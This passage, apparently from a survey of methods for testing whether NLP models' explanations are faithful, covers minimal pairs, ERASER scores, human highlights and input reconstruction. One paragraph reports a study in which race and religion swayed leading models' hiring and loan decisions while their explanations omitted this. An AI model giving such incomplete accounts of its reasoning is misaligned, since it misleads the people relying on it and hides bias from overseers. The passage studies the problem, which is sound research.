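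ComVE has two drawbacks as a source of minimal pairs. A model in the first subtask sees both statements at once, so it doesn't give a separate answer for each. To get separate answers, a researcher would have to show each statement alone and ask whether it makes sense, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a harder version of the task. Some edits are also larger than they look. In the example, the turkey becomes an elephant, but "a fridge" also becomes "the fridge".

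### Inference pairs that crowdworkers edited

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) made minimal pairs from existing SNLI items. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to edit the text so that a different label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers edited only the hypothesis in one set of tasks and only the premise in the other. In both sets, the goal was one edit for each of the two labels that the original item did not have.

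One premise is that an older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. One worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" to get an entailment. Another edit, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral.

Three different workers then judged whether each edited pair had the intended label, and the researchers settled any case without a unanimous vote. They kept an item only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the dataset for training, reports 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

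Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT on SNLI pairs and tested it on the original and edited pairs. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 original and edited pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

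Even with 500,000 training pairs, BERT's accuracy fell 36 points when only the premise was edited. The accuracy of a classifier that read only the hypotheses fell further, from 69.0% on the original pairs to 15.4% on the pairs with edited premises, about half of what guessing would achieve.

This number can be predicted from the classifier's 69% accuracy on the original pairs. Because the classifier never sees the premise, it must give a hypothesis the same label every time. Each original hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each of the other labels. If the classifier was right about the original pair, it gets both edited pairs wrong. If it was wrong, it gets exactly one of the two right. Its expected accuracy on the edited pairs is therefore half of its 31% error rate on the originals, or 15.5%.

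Edited premises are a strong control because the hypothesis stays the same, so no shortcut that depends on the hypothesis alone can produce two different answers. Edited hypotheses are a weaker control. The classifier got 53.2% of them right, well above the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label, which suggests that the rewritten hypotheses contain some of the same giveaway words as the originals.

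Adding edited pairs to the training data made BERT's scores more even, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) suggests that the benefit does not extend far beyond these pairs.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the experts who built a dataset make small changes to items from its test set, usually altering the correct answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits should be small enough to preserve any accidental clues in the original item, so that a model relying on those clues will give the same answer again and get it wrong.

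The editors worked without models, because seeing a model's answers would have led them to target that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 edited examples each. In one example, an editor changed the claim "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", which turns an argument against the claim into an argument for it. Models at or near the state of the art at the time scored lower on the edited examples than on the originals for all ten datasets. The largest drop was about 26 points, on a reading task with numerical questions. Consistency, the share of sets in which a model got the original and every edited version right, was often lower still.

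| Dataset | Task | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

The edited examples might be harder or more confusing than the originals. To check, the researchers took examples from four datasets and tested themselves on versions that other team members had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The 6.8-point drop was on a dataset where the model lost 15.1 points, so harder examples probably account for some but not all of the model's loss there.

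Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that the model has not learned the task properly, but right answers do not prove that it has, because nobody can write every possible edit.

SNLI is not among the ten datasets, and none of them appears in Wiegreffe and Marasović's list of datasets with free-text explanations. Researchers could use the changed words to test explanations on these sets, but would have no human-written reasons for comparison.

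### WinoWhy: reasons for both halves

The Winograd Schema Challenge is an older set of minimal pairs about pronouns. In "The fish ate the worm. It was hungry", the pronoun refers to the fish. If "hungry" becomes "tasty", it refers to the worm. *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) collected reasons for the answers to all 273 questions. For each question, five workers each wrote a reason, and five others judged each reason. The researchers accepted the 992 of 1,365 reasons that at least four of the five judges found plausible.

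They then made a test in which a model must separate good reasons from bad ones. For each question, they combined the human reasons with reasons people had given for the other half of the pair and five written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After another round of judging, they kept 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones, and dropped those the judges disagreed on.

The best model, a version of BERT's successor RoBERTa with extra training on similar questions, got 87.6% of the pronouns right but only 58.2% of the reasons. Calling every reason bad would have scored 55.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models answer the pronoun questions from statistical patterns, without understanding the reasons. That may well be true of these models, but they were rating other people's reasons, not explaining their own answers. A model could fail at this and still describe its own decisions accurately.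 The researchers also scored each reason by the probability the model gave its text, which is a crude way to get a judgment.

WinoWhy unexpectedly found that some reasons fit both halves of a pair. In one pair, the first sentence says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too small, and the second says because it is too large. Judges accepted "Only small objects can fit into large objects" as a reason for both answers, although "it" is the suitcase in the first sentence and the trophy in the second.

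Later work has produced more variants of Winograd questions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) cites WinoWhat (2025), which paraphrases sentences from WinoGrande, a much larger Winograd-style dataset, and labels them by the kind of common sense involved.

### From a pair to a claim about an explanation

One of the edited SNLI items shows how a pair could test an explanation. The premise describes a young man standing at a grill, and the hypothesis is "A man is outside". The original label is entailment, and a worker changed it to neutral by replacing "grill" with "chair".

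Suppose a model answers "entailment" when an example contains "grill" and "neutral" when that word is changed to "chair". Nothing else changed, so the word affected the answer, and the model's explanation of its first answer should involve the grill. "People usually grill outdoors" does, but "The man is laughing and pointing at something" omits a factor the answer depended on, so it is unfaithful at least in that respect.

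This check uses only the choice of edit from the human annotation, so it doesn't need a gold label or a human explanation. If the model had wrongly answered "contradiction" for the chair, the word would still have affected its answer, and its explanation would still have to account for that. The check fits Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using gold labels to judge faithfulness.

If the model answers "entailment" both times, it has made a mistake about the chair or is insensitive to a difference that matters, but neither makes its explanation unfaithful. For example, the model might answer "entailment" whenever a hypothesis says that somebody is outside, and an explanation that stated this would be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise treats an unchanged label after one of its own edits as no evidence about the explanation.

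If the model had explained its first answer by saying that people usually grill outdoors, giving the same answer without the grill would be a reason to suspect that the explanation was unfaithful, but not proof. The model might have relied on the grill the first time and on something else the second time, such as a guess that people who point at things are usually outdoors. Removing the grill could also have lowered its confidence a lot without changing the label.

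A model's low score on a contrast set limits how many of its explanations can be checked, but it doesn't show that they are unfaithful. On a task with two labels, a model that gets both examples in a pair right must have changed its answer. BERT did this on at least 78% of the IMDb pairs, so those pairs could be used to check its explanations. Researchers also need to make sure that the answer did not change by chance, so Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study had models always choose the most likely next word.

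Even when the answer flips, it is not obvious how to decide whether an explanation accounts for the edit. Searching the explanation for the changed word is easy but unreliable. "Only small objects can fit into large objects" would pass this test for either half of the trophy pair because it contains both "small" and "large", but it doesn't say which object is too big. The search would also miss an explanation that describes the change in different words.

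### Edits for people and edits for models

The edits in these pairs are meant to change a human reader's answer, but a model may respond to a different effect of the same edit. Replacing the turkey with an elephant makes the object too large for a fridge, but it also replaces a word that often appears near "fridge" with one that rarely does. A model could reject the elephant sentence only because it is unusual, and then explain that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. That explanation would pass the test because it mentions the changed word, even though size did not affect the answer. A second pair with a small object that people rarely keep in a fridge, such as a stapler, would help separate the two possibilities.

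The edit a person chose is also only one of many possible edits. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each film review, and their changes overlapped by 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and by 16% for the longest. The words a worker left alone may matter as much as the words they changed, so an explanation that cites the unchanged words is not necessarily wrong. An explanation has to include the changed words only if changing them affected the model's answer.

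Some researchers look for edits that change a model's prediction, regardless of how people would judge the edits. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a program that searches for small, fluent edits that do this. Its best version succeeded for at least 91.5% of inputs on each of three tasks. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model rewrite a text over several rounds, with feedback after each attempt. On SNLI, feedback about which words had most influenced the prediction worked less well than other kinds. The researchers conclude that changing only those words is often not enough to reverse an inference label.

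Other studies ask the model to make the edit. Madsen and colleagues told models to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few changes as possible. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does the same with SNLI. The model decides whether a paragraph entails a statement, edits the paragraph so that it no longer does, and then classifies the edited version. The edit is the explanation, because it implies that this change would alter the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was wrong, which would not follow if a person had chosen the edit.

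*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to change one concept in a question, such as a fact about a person, while keeping the others fixed, and to judge whether the new question is coherent. Siegel and colleagues mention a similar experiment on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, in which paired inputs showed that details such as race and religion affected leading models' decisions but did not appear in their explanations. Unlike the edits in this section's datasets, changing a person's race or religion should not change the correct decision.

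*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) takes explanations that contrast two possible answers and swaps the positions of the answers within them. The question stays the same, so the swap tests whether a model's answer depends on the explanation. The more the model's accuracy falls, the more it was relying on the contrast.

No published study seems to have tested explanations directly by taking human-edited pairs, keeping those on which a model changes its answer, and comparing its explanations with the changed words. Wiegreffe and Marasović suggested in 2021 that datasets of this kind could be used to study explanations. The revised SNLI pairs are the obvious place to start, since e-SNLI already has human explanations for SNLI items. Those explanations cover only the original labels, but the test needs only the edits. It would also avoid the problem that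 randomly inserted words rarely change a model's answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of such insertions changed the answer of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B.

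## Comparing model explanations with the words people highlighted

A minimal pair shows which words the correct answer depends on, but someone has to write the second version. Highlights are much more common, because annotators marked words throughout e-SNLI and CoS-E. The simplest way to use them is to list the words that supposedly mattered for a model's answer and count how many a person also marked. The list can come from the model itself or from a method that analyses its computation.

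### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with human highlights into a common format. Besides e-SNLI and CoS-E, they cover film reviews, fact checking, two kinds of reading comprehension, and reports of medical trials, from which a model must infer whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. The texts range in length from single sentences in e-SNLI to an average of almost 4,800 tokens in the trial reports.

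ERASER has several overlap scores. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both highlights divided by the number in either, and a model's highlight counts as a match if its IOU is above 0.5. Token F1 combines precision (the share of the model's words that the person marked) and recall (the share of the person's words that the model found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Many methods give each word an importance score instead of selecting words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues measured how well the scores rank the words the person marked above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking.

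Since agreement with people measures only plausibility, they added two scores for faithfulness. In both, p is the probability the model gives to its own original answer:

- comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the selected words)
- sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(selected words alone)

If the selected words produced the answer, removing them should lower p a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should barely change p, so sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

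Neither formula contains a gold label or a human highlight. The highlights are used only when a method scores every word and researchers must choose how many top words to select. DeYoung and colleagues based that number on the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. They also reported a version that averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which uses no human annotation.

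### One item, three scores

In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch beside a cushion, holding a pencil. The hypothesis is "The man is laying down on the couch", and the gold label is contradiction. The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying".

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" and names "sits", "laying" and "down" as the words behind its answer. The probabilities in this table are invented.

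| What the model reads | Probability of "contradiction" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Both sentences in full | 0.92 |
| Both sentences without the three words | 0.87 |
| Only the three words | 0.40 |

The two highlights share two of their three distinct words, so IOU is 0.67 and the explanation counts as a match. Precision is 0.67 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8.

The faithfulness scores are poor. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.87 = 0.05, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. Without the three words, the hypothesis reads "The man is on the couch", which follows from the premise, but the model still answers "contradiction". Its explanation highlights the words a person would, but they had almost no effect on its answer. The model may have learned that hypotheses with somebody on a couch are usually false, since a couch is an easy way to contradict a caption about people doing something outdoors.

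In real results, too, greater overlap with people's highlights does not always mean greater faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues scored three explanation methods on a BERT-based classifier. Attention uses the weights with which the network combines information from different words. Gradients estimate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with different words deleted and estimates each word's effect from the results.

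| Method | CoS-E: overlap | CoS-E: compr. | CoS-E: suff. | e-SNLI: overlap | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On e-SNLI, LIME did best on all three scores. On CoS-E, it agreed with the words people highlighted less than random scores did, but it still had the best faithfulness scores. Someone choosing a method for CoS-E by overlap would have picked attention, whose comprehensiveness was barely better than random. LIME has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the faithfulness scores work by deleting words.

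### Why matching words are not enough

The argument from overlap to faithfulness needs four premises:

1. The person's highlight contains the words that justify the gold label.
2. The model's answer is the gold label.
3. The words in the model's explanation match the person's highlight.
4. The words that justify the answer to a person are the words that produced it in the model.

If these premises were true, the words in the explanation would be the ones that produced the model's answer. An overlap score measures only the match in premise 3.

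When a model answers wrongly, the words people highlighted support a different answer from the one the model gave. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) therefore had models name the words that support the correct label when measuring agreement with people, and the words behind the model's own answer when measuring faithfulness. Using the correct label makes the comparison with people fair, but the words the model names may then explain an answer it never gave.

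A model may reach the right answer differently than people do. Besides "sleeping", the words that hint at the label in SNLI include those about animals and the outdoors, which are much more common in entailment pairs than in other pairs, according to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025).

A model can evidently reach the right label from words other than the ones people highlighted. One of ERASER's baselines has one component that selects words and another that answers from those words alone. When DeYoung and colleagues trained it on e-SNLI with both labels and human highlights, it scored 0.917 on the task, and the words it selected had a token F1 of 0.692 against the human highlights. When they trained it with labels only, it scored almost as well on the task, 0.903, but the token F1 fell to 0.379.

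Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, partly because faithfulness can have legal consequences. An overlap score cannot detect that such an explanation is unfaithful, and a high score makes it look like the best kind of explanation.

### Do accurate models rely on the highlighted words?

Researchers can test the fourth premise directly by treating the human highlight as the model's explanation and computing its sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Carton, Rathore and Tan did this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) for six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They subtracted the sufficiency difference from 1 so that a higher score is better on both measures.

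RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of the six datasets human highlights were less sufficient for it than for either of two simple classifiers, logistic regression and random forests. Simple models add up evidence from separate words, so a few strong words can determine their prediction. A model that also uses the surrounding text is affected more when that text is removed.

On e-SNLI, the human highlights had a sufficiency of 0.77 for RoBERTa. Their comprehensiveness was the highest of the six datasets, whose scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5. So the highlighted words mattered to RoBERTa, but it kept much of its confidence when they were removed.

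The man on the couch is one of Carton and colleagues' examples. For the model they tested, the human highlight had a comprehensiveness of 0.999 and a sufficiency of 0.002. Without "sits" and "laying," the model no longer made its prediction, but those two words alone gave the prediction almost no support. They attribute this to the model, which had apparently not learned that a person can't sit and lie down at the same time. A person needs only those two words, so the low sufficiency score reflects the model more than the highlight.

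Scores also depend on what a model outputs when it gets no text. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks, the model had learned to answer "no attack" by default. It gave the same answer for an empty highlight, so the empty highlight looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty input, and they warn against comparing scores across models without such a correction.

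They also trained a new RoBERTa model that received only the highlighted words as input. On e-SNLI, it was more accurate than the model trained on the full sentences. This is weaker support for human highlights than it seems, because the highlighting rules differed by label and probably gave away some of the answers. People marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs, where they marked none in the premise. A model could therefore learn a good deal about the label from how much text was highlighted and where, without understanding the text.

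### Why highlights cannot justify "neutral"

The low share for neutral pairs follows from what the label means. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes "true neutral" pairs, where the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, from "conflicting neutral" pairs, where the annotator finds strong reasons for both. A true neutral label rests on something missing from the premise, which annotators cannot highlight.

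In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, the premise describes a shirtless man wearing white shorts, and the hypothesis is "A man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk." The highlighted words are "man" and "running on the sidewalk". These words identify the claim that lacks support, but a reader has to check the whole premise to see that the support is missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović list this highlight as not sufficient.

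A sufficiency test makes little sense here. Without a premise, the claim that a man is running on the sidewalk is neutral, but so is almost every other claim. A model can therefore give the right answer from the highlighted words alone whether or not those words matter.

Comprehensiveness still works for such pairs. If researchers delete "running on the sidewalk", the rest of the hypothesis mentions only a man in white shorts, which the premise supports. A model that relied on the deleted words should therefore move towards "entailment". In Carton and colleagues' results, comprehensiveness was fairly similar across the three labels, even though the highlights differed a lot in length.

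The e-SNLI annotators found neutral pairs confusing too. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they tended to focus on details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when the label depends on details of the hypothesis that are missing from the premise. Because they were not allowed to highlight premise words for these pairs, a model that names one loses overlap points even if that word affected its answer.

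### Workers and instructions

Overlap scores also depend on who made the highlights and what the researchers told them. DeYoung and colleagues report high agreement between e-SNLI annotators (kappa 0.74), but they compared each person with the majority of three, which includes that person's own vote. For *LiTEx*, two new annotators highlighted 201 e-SNLI items after reading the original explanations. Their highlights had an IOU of 0.89 with each other but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original highlights. A model could match one of the new annotators exactly and still score only about 0.7 against the original highlights.

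People also highlight words that they don't use in their reasons. In LiveNLI, the written explanations mentioned 57% of the highlighted words on average, according to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*. Many annotators marked whole clauses and then discussed only a few words from them.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how the choice of workers and the instructions affect the highlights. They had Mechanical Turk workers highlight words in 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 one-line film reviews from SST-2, a sentiment dataset. Among workers who had more than 80% of their past tasks approved, about 17% of CoS-E submissions had no highlighted words, although the instructions said that this would lead to rejection. The figure was 1.7% among workers with more than 95% approved,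 but some of them still did bad work, such as highlighting only the first word or a random selection of words like "the" and "is".

Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers and gave them seven versions of the instructions. Some asked for words that "support" the answer, others for words "critical for predicting" it, and two included examples. One asked workers to mark a word if removing it would decrease their confidence in the answer. For the film reviews, this version produced the shortest highlights, about 21% of the words, and the highest agreement. An example that showed long phrases raised the share to 45%.

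They also compared the highlights with those of five explanation methods applied to BERT. Integrated gradients agreed best with people under two of the seven instructions and came third under the other five. Its kappa was 0.47 when workers had to imagine removing each word, and 0.34 when they saw examples with long phrases. The model and its explanations were the same each time, so the ranking changed only because the instructions changed.

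Most of these findings did not hold on CoS-E. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because its questions are short, people agree more about common sense than about films, and their CoS-E model was not very accurate. They did not test e-SNLI, whose instructions were stricter than most of theirs. The gaps between the best methods were also small, and the scores come from only 100 reviews. But the experiment shows that a method can gain or lose agreement with people for reasons unrelated to the model.

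### Agreement and faithfulness in language models

Fayyaz and colleagues studied agreement and faithfulness together in five language models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They either asked a model to name the important words or computed them from its attention weights and gradients. To measure faithfulness, they masked the selected words and counted how often the model's answer changed.

Their results before any extra training include an extreme case in which a model's explanations overlapped with human highlights even though its answers hardly depended on the input. The 7B version of Llama 2 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI items and got only about 38% right. When it was asked which words supported the correct label, the words it named had an F1 of 45.7 (out of 100) with the human highlights, compared with 26.5 for random words. But masking the words it gave as reasons for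 its own answers changed only 1.3% of those answers, and masking every word in both sentences changed none.

Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the three open models on 5,000 e-SNLI items, which made them much more accurate. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers masked different sets of words.

| Masked words | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
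| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Chosen by gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Highlighted by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| All | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, the words the model named mattered less than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes didn't follow the instructions and listed too few words or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

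The human highlights did at least as well as any other method, which is the best evidence for the fourth premise. Once a model has learned the task from examples like these, the words that justify the label to a person are often words the model needs. But this holds only on average. Even after training, masking the human highlight left about half of the answers unchanged, so when an explanation matches the highlight on a single item, that is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful for that item.

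*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested four open models on film reviews and on news articles about forced labor, and asked for explanations only when the model's answer was correct. On the English reviews, the kappa between the words the models named and the human highlights was mostly 0.53 to 0.60. The words from a method that traces the output back through the network had almost no agreement with the highlights. Yet masking either set of words lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts, so the two methods did not differ consistently in faithfulness.

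Some research on free-text explanations points the other way. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o grade several models' explanations on e-SNLI and ComVE, using human explanations as references. It found that models with more plausible explanations also had more faithful ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. The researchers caution that their sample was small. The correlation is also across models, so it may mean only that better models do better on both measures, and it doesn't show that a given model's more plausible explanations are its more faithful ones.

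### When the model edits the text itself

The words a model edits can also indicate which words decide its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compares such edits with human highlights, using the film reviews and e-SNLI items from ERASER. The study covers ten models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion parameters) and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (1.5 to 72 billion).

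Each model makes a small edit meant to reverse its own answer. For e-SNLI, it edits the premise. The researchers measure faithfulness by the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the answer changes, and agreement with people by the share of edits that fall on human-highlighted words.

Both measures rose with model size. Across all combinations of model, task and prompt, the rank correlation with size was 0.87 for the flip rate and 0.78 for the share of edits on highlighted words. With each doubling in size, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points and the share of edits on highlighted words by about 3. On e-SNLI, the flip rate rose from 20% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 51% to 94% for Qwen. The share of edits on highlighted words rose from 26% to 51% for Llama and from 34% to 50% for Qwen. The lack of premise highlights in neutral pairs may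 have lowered these shares.

The researchers tried three prompts. The plain prompt asked for the edit in a new conversation. The chat-history prompt asked for it in the same conversation as the original answer. The rationale-guided prompt first had the model list the words that had caused its answer, and then change only some of those. These are the averages over the 20 combinations of model and task:

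| Prompt | Flip rate | Edits on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.8% | 40.1% |
| Chat history | 65.4% | 42.7% |
| Rationale-guided | 62.9% | 46.5% |

The rationale-guided prompt produced the most human-like edits in 15 of the 20 combinations. The researchers report that it also lowered faithfulness, which they attribute to the structure it imposed on the edits. It flipped fewer answers than the chat-history prompt in 13 combinations but more than the plain prompt in 11, so the evidence that it lowers faithfulness is mixed. The evidence is clearest for the three largest Qwen models, where the rationale-guided prompt usually made the edits more human-like but had the lowest flip rate of the three prompts on both tasks.

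### Could a good editor do this without self-knowledge?

A model may achieve a high flip rate even if it cannot identify the words that decided its original answer. Suppose such a model is good at the task. To turn a bad review into a good one, it replaces "dull" with "engaging". Any good classifier will now call the review positive, so the model will too.

This would also explain both correlations with size. Larger models are better at editing and classifying, so their edits should succeed more often. People highlight the words that justify the correct label, so a model that edits well will usually change those words to change the label.

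Researchers could test this objection by having a different model write the edits. If Qwen's answers flipped just as often after Llama's edits as after its own, the flip rate would measure skill at the task. A higher flip rate after Qwen's own edits would suggest some knowledge specific to Qwen. The study did not make this comparison, so it cannot rule out the objection.

Wrong answers would also be informative. In one of the sample prompts, the model wrongly decides that "An animal is running outside" entails a statement about a dog chasing a ball across a field. An editor who relied on general knowledge would see nothing to change, because the correct answer is already "no". The sample edit changes the animal to a cat, and the model's answer becomes "no". An edit like this would show that the model had treated "animal" as close enough to "dog". The published flip rates do not separate right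 answers from wrong ones.

The edits can still be faithful despite the objection, because if an edit changes the answer, the answer depended on something in the edited words, whoever chose them. But the objection undermines using a high flip rate as evidence that models know why they answer as they do.

### Deletion makes strange sentences

Most of the faithfulness results above come from deleting or masking words. A common objection is that this produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. If a model reads only "sits" and "laying down", its confidence may fall sharply because the input is nonsense, even if those words decided its original answer. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not settled whether such tests measure faithfulness.

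The reply can explain why a model's confidence falls, so it casts doubt on high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency. It is much less able to explain unchanged confidence. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence after somebody deletes the words it named, it did not need those words, however odd the remaining text was. They might still have contributed, since the text may contain other evidence for the same answer.

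Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the result depends on how words are removed. They kept the top 20% of words ranked by attention or gradients, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, which preserves the length. They then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserve the model's prediction less well than the explanation's words do. Because random selections also leave strange text, a high win rate is hard to attribute to strangeness alone.

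In their example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty input 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the effect. They beat 46 of 50 random selections, a win rate of 92%. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them lowers the probability to 0.61 and the win rate to 68%.

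Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On e-SNLI, attention in the 3B version of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% with deletion but 43% with replacement, which is worse than random. For the 7B Qwen 2.5, the win rate was about 77% with both deletion and replacement, which is better evidence that its attention scores pick out words that matter. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method on the English datasets did worse than random words.

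They also checked whether the explanations that agreed most with people were the most faithful. For GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, they compared each e-SNLI item's win rate with the overlap between the explanation and the human highlight. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03, with about 350 to 490 items each. They could have missed a weak relation, since samples of this size reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more.

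This is the most direct test of the argument from overlap, because it compares explanations by the same model, and overlap did not predict faithfulness. But these models may be a poor choice for the test. In Basu and Chakraborty's runs, GPT-2 got 31% to 34% of the e-SNLI labels right, which is chance level. Fayyaz and colleagues found that a version of Mistral 7B without extra training also got 31% right, and that masking all the words never changed its answer. If a model hardly uses the sentences, no selection of words can explain its answers well, so there is little faithfulness for human agreement to predict. The win rate is also a noisy measure, as the results for Llama 3.2 suggest, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Repeating the comparison on models that have learned the task would show whether the correlation stays near zero when human highlights are most likely to match the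 model's reasons.

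## Turning an explanation into a new input

Researchers can test a highlight by deleting the highlighted words, but a free-text explanation often gives a reason that appears nowhere in the input. If a model rejects the sentence "He went to a lawyer to cure his sickness" and explains that lawyers do not treat people, deleting words cannot remove that fact. Several studies therefore use the explanation to build a new input and run the model again. If the stated reason produced the first answer, it should also determine the answer to the new input.

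### A sentence pair made from an explanation

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) call their version the input reconstruction test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, which also introduced the better-known test that inserts words into the input. They trained T5 models to answer and explain e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE items, then tried to turn the models' own explanations into new items.

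For e-SNLI, they relied on the annotators' templates for each label, which cover 97.4% of the human explanations in the training set. Models trained on that text write in much the same way. The test has four steps:

1. Match the model's explanation to a template, such as "X is the same as Y".
2. Use X as a new premise and Y as a new hypothesis.
3. Drop the item unless X and Y are both sentences with a subject and a verb.
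4. Run the model on the new pair, and count the explanation as unfaithful if the label differs from the original one.

In one item, the premise describes many people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model labeled this "neutral", with the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The new input made from this explanation has the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", which the model labeled "entailment". This is a convincing failure because the original answer probably depended on the work building, which the explanation left out.

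In another item, a model answered "contradiction" but explained that people riding bicycles are not necessarily friends, which is a reason for "neutral". On the new pair it answered "neutral", so the test detected an explanation that supported a different label from its original answer.

The researchers built four kinds of system. They used either one model for both the answer and the explanation or a separate model for each, and the model that wrote the explanation either had a label to justify or did not. The table gives percentages of the whole test set.

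| System | e-SNLI: convertible | e-SNLI: judged unfaithful | ComVE: judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no label given | 39.5 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Two models, no label given | 40.0 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| One model, label given | 44.9 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Two models, label given | 43.3 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

The e-SNLI failure rates look low partly because more than half of the explanations were never turned into test inputs. Among those that were, about 17% to 24% failed. The templates match nearly all explanations, but some matches don't yield sentences. "A dog is a type of animal", for example, yields only "a dog" and "animal". The test therefore covers mostly explanations that restate whole clauses and leaves out short definitions, which are a common way to justify an entailment.

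The test relies on the annotators' habits of wording, so it would not work on a model that explains e-SNLI answers in its own style. It does not use an item's gold label or human explanation.

CoS-E explanations follow no such patterns, so Atanasova and colleagues could not write conversion rules for them. They suggest training a model on a few handwritten conversions instead. For the question about why people couldn't understand a drunk man, the explanation "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking" might become the question "What do drunk people have difficulty with?", with "speaking" replacing "slurred speech" among the options.

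### On ComVE, almost any sensible sentence passes

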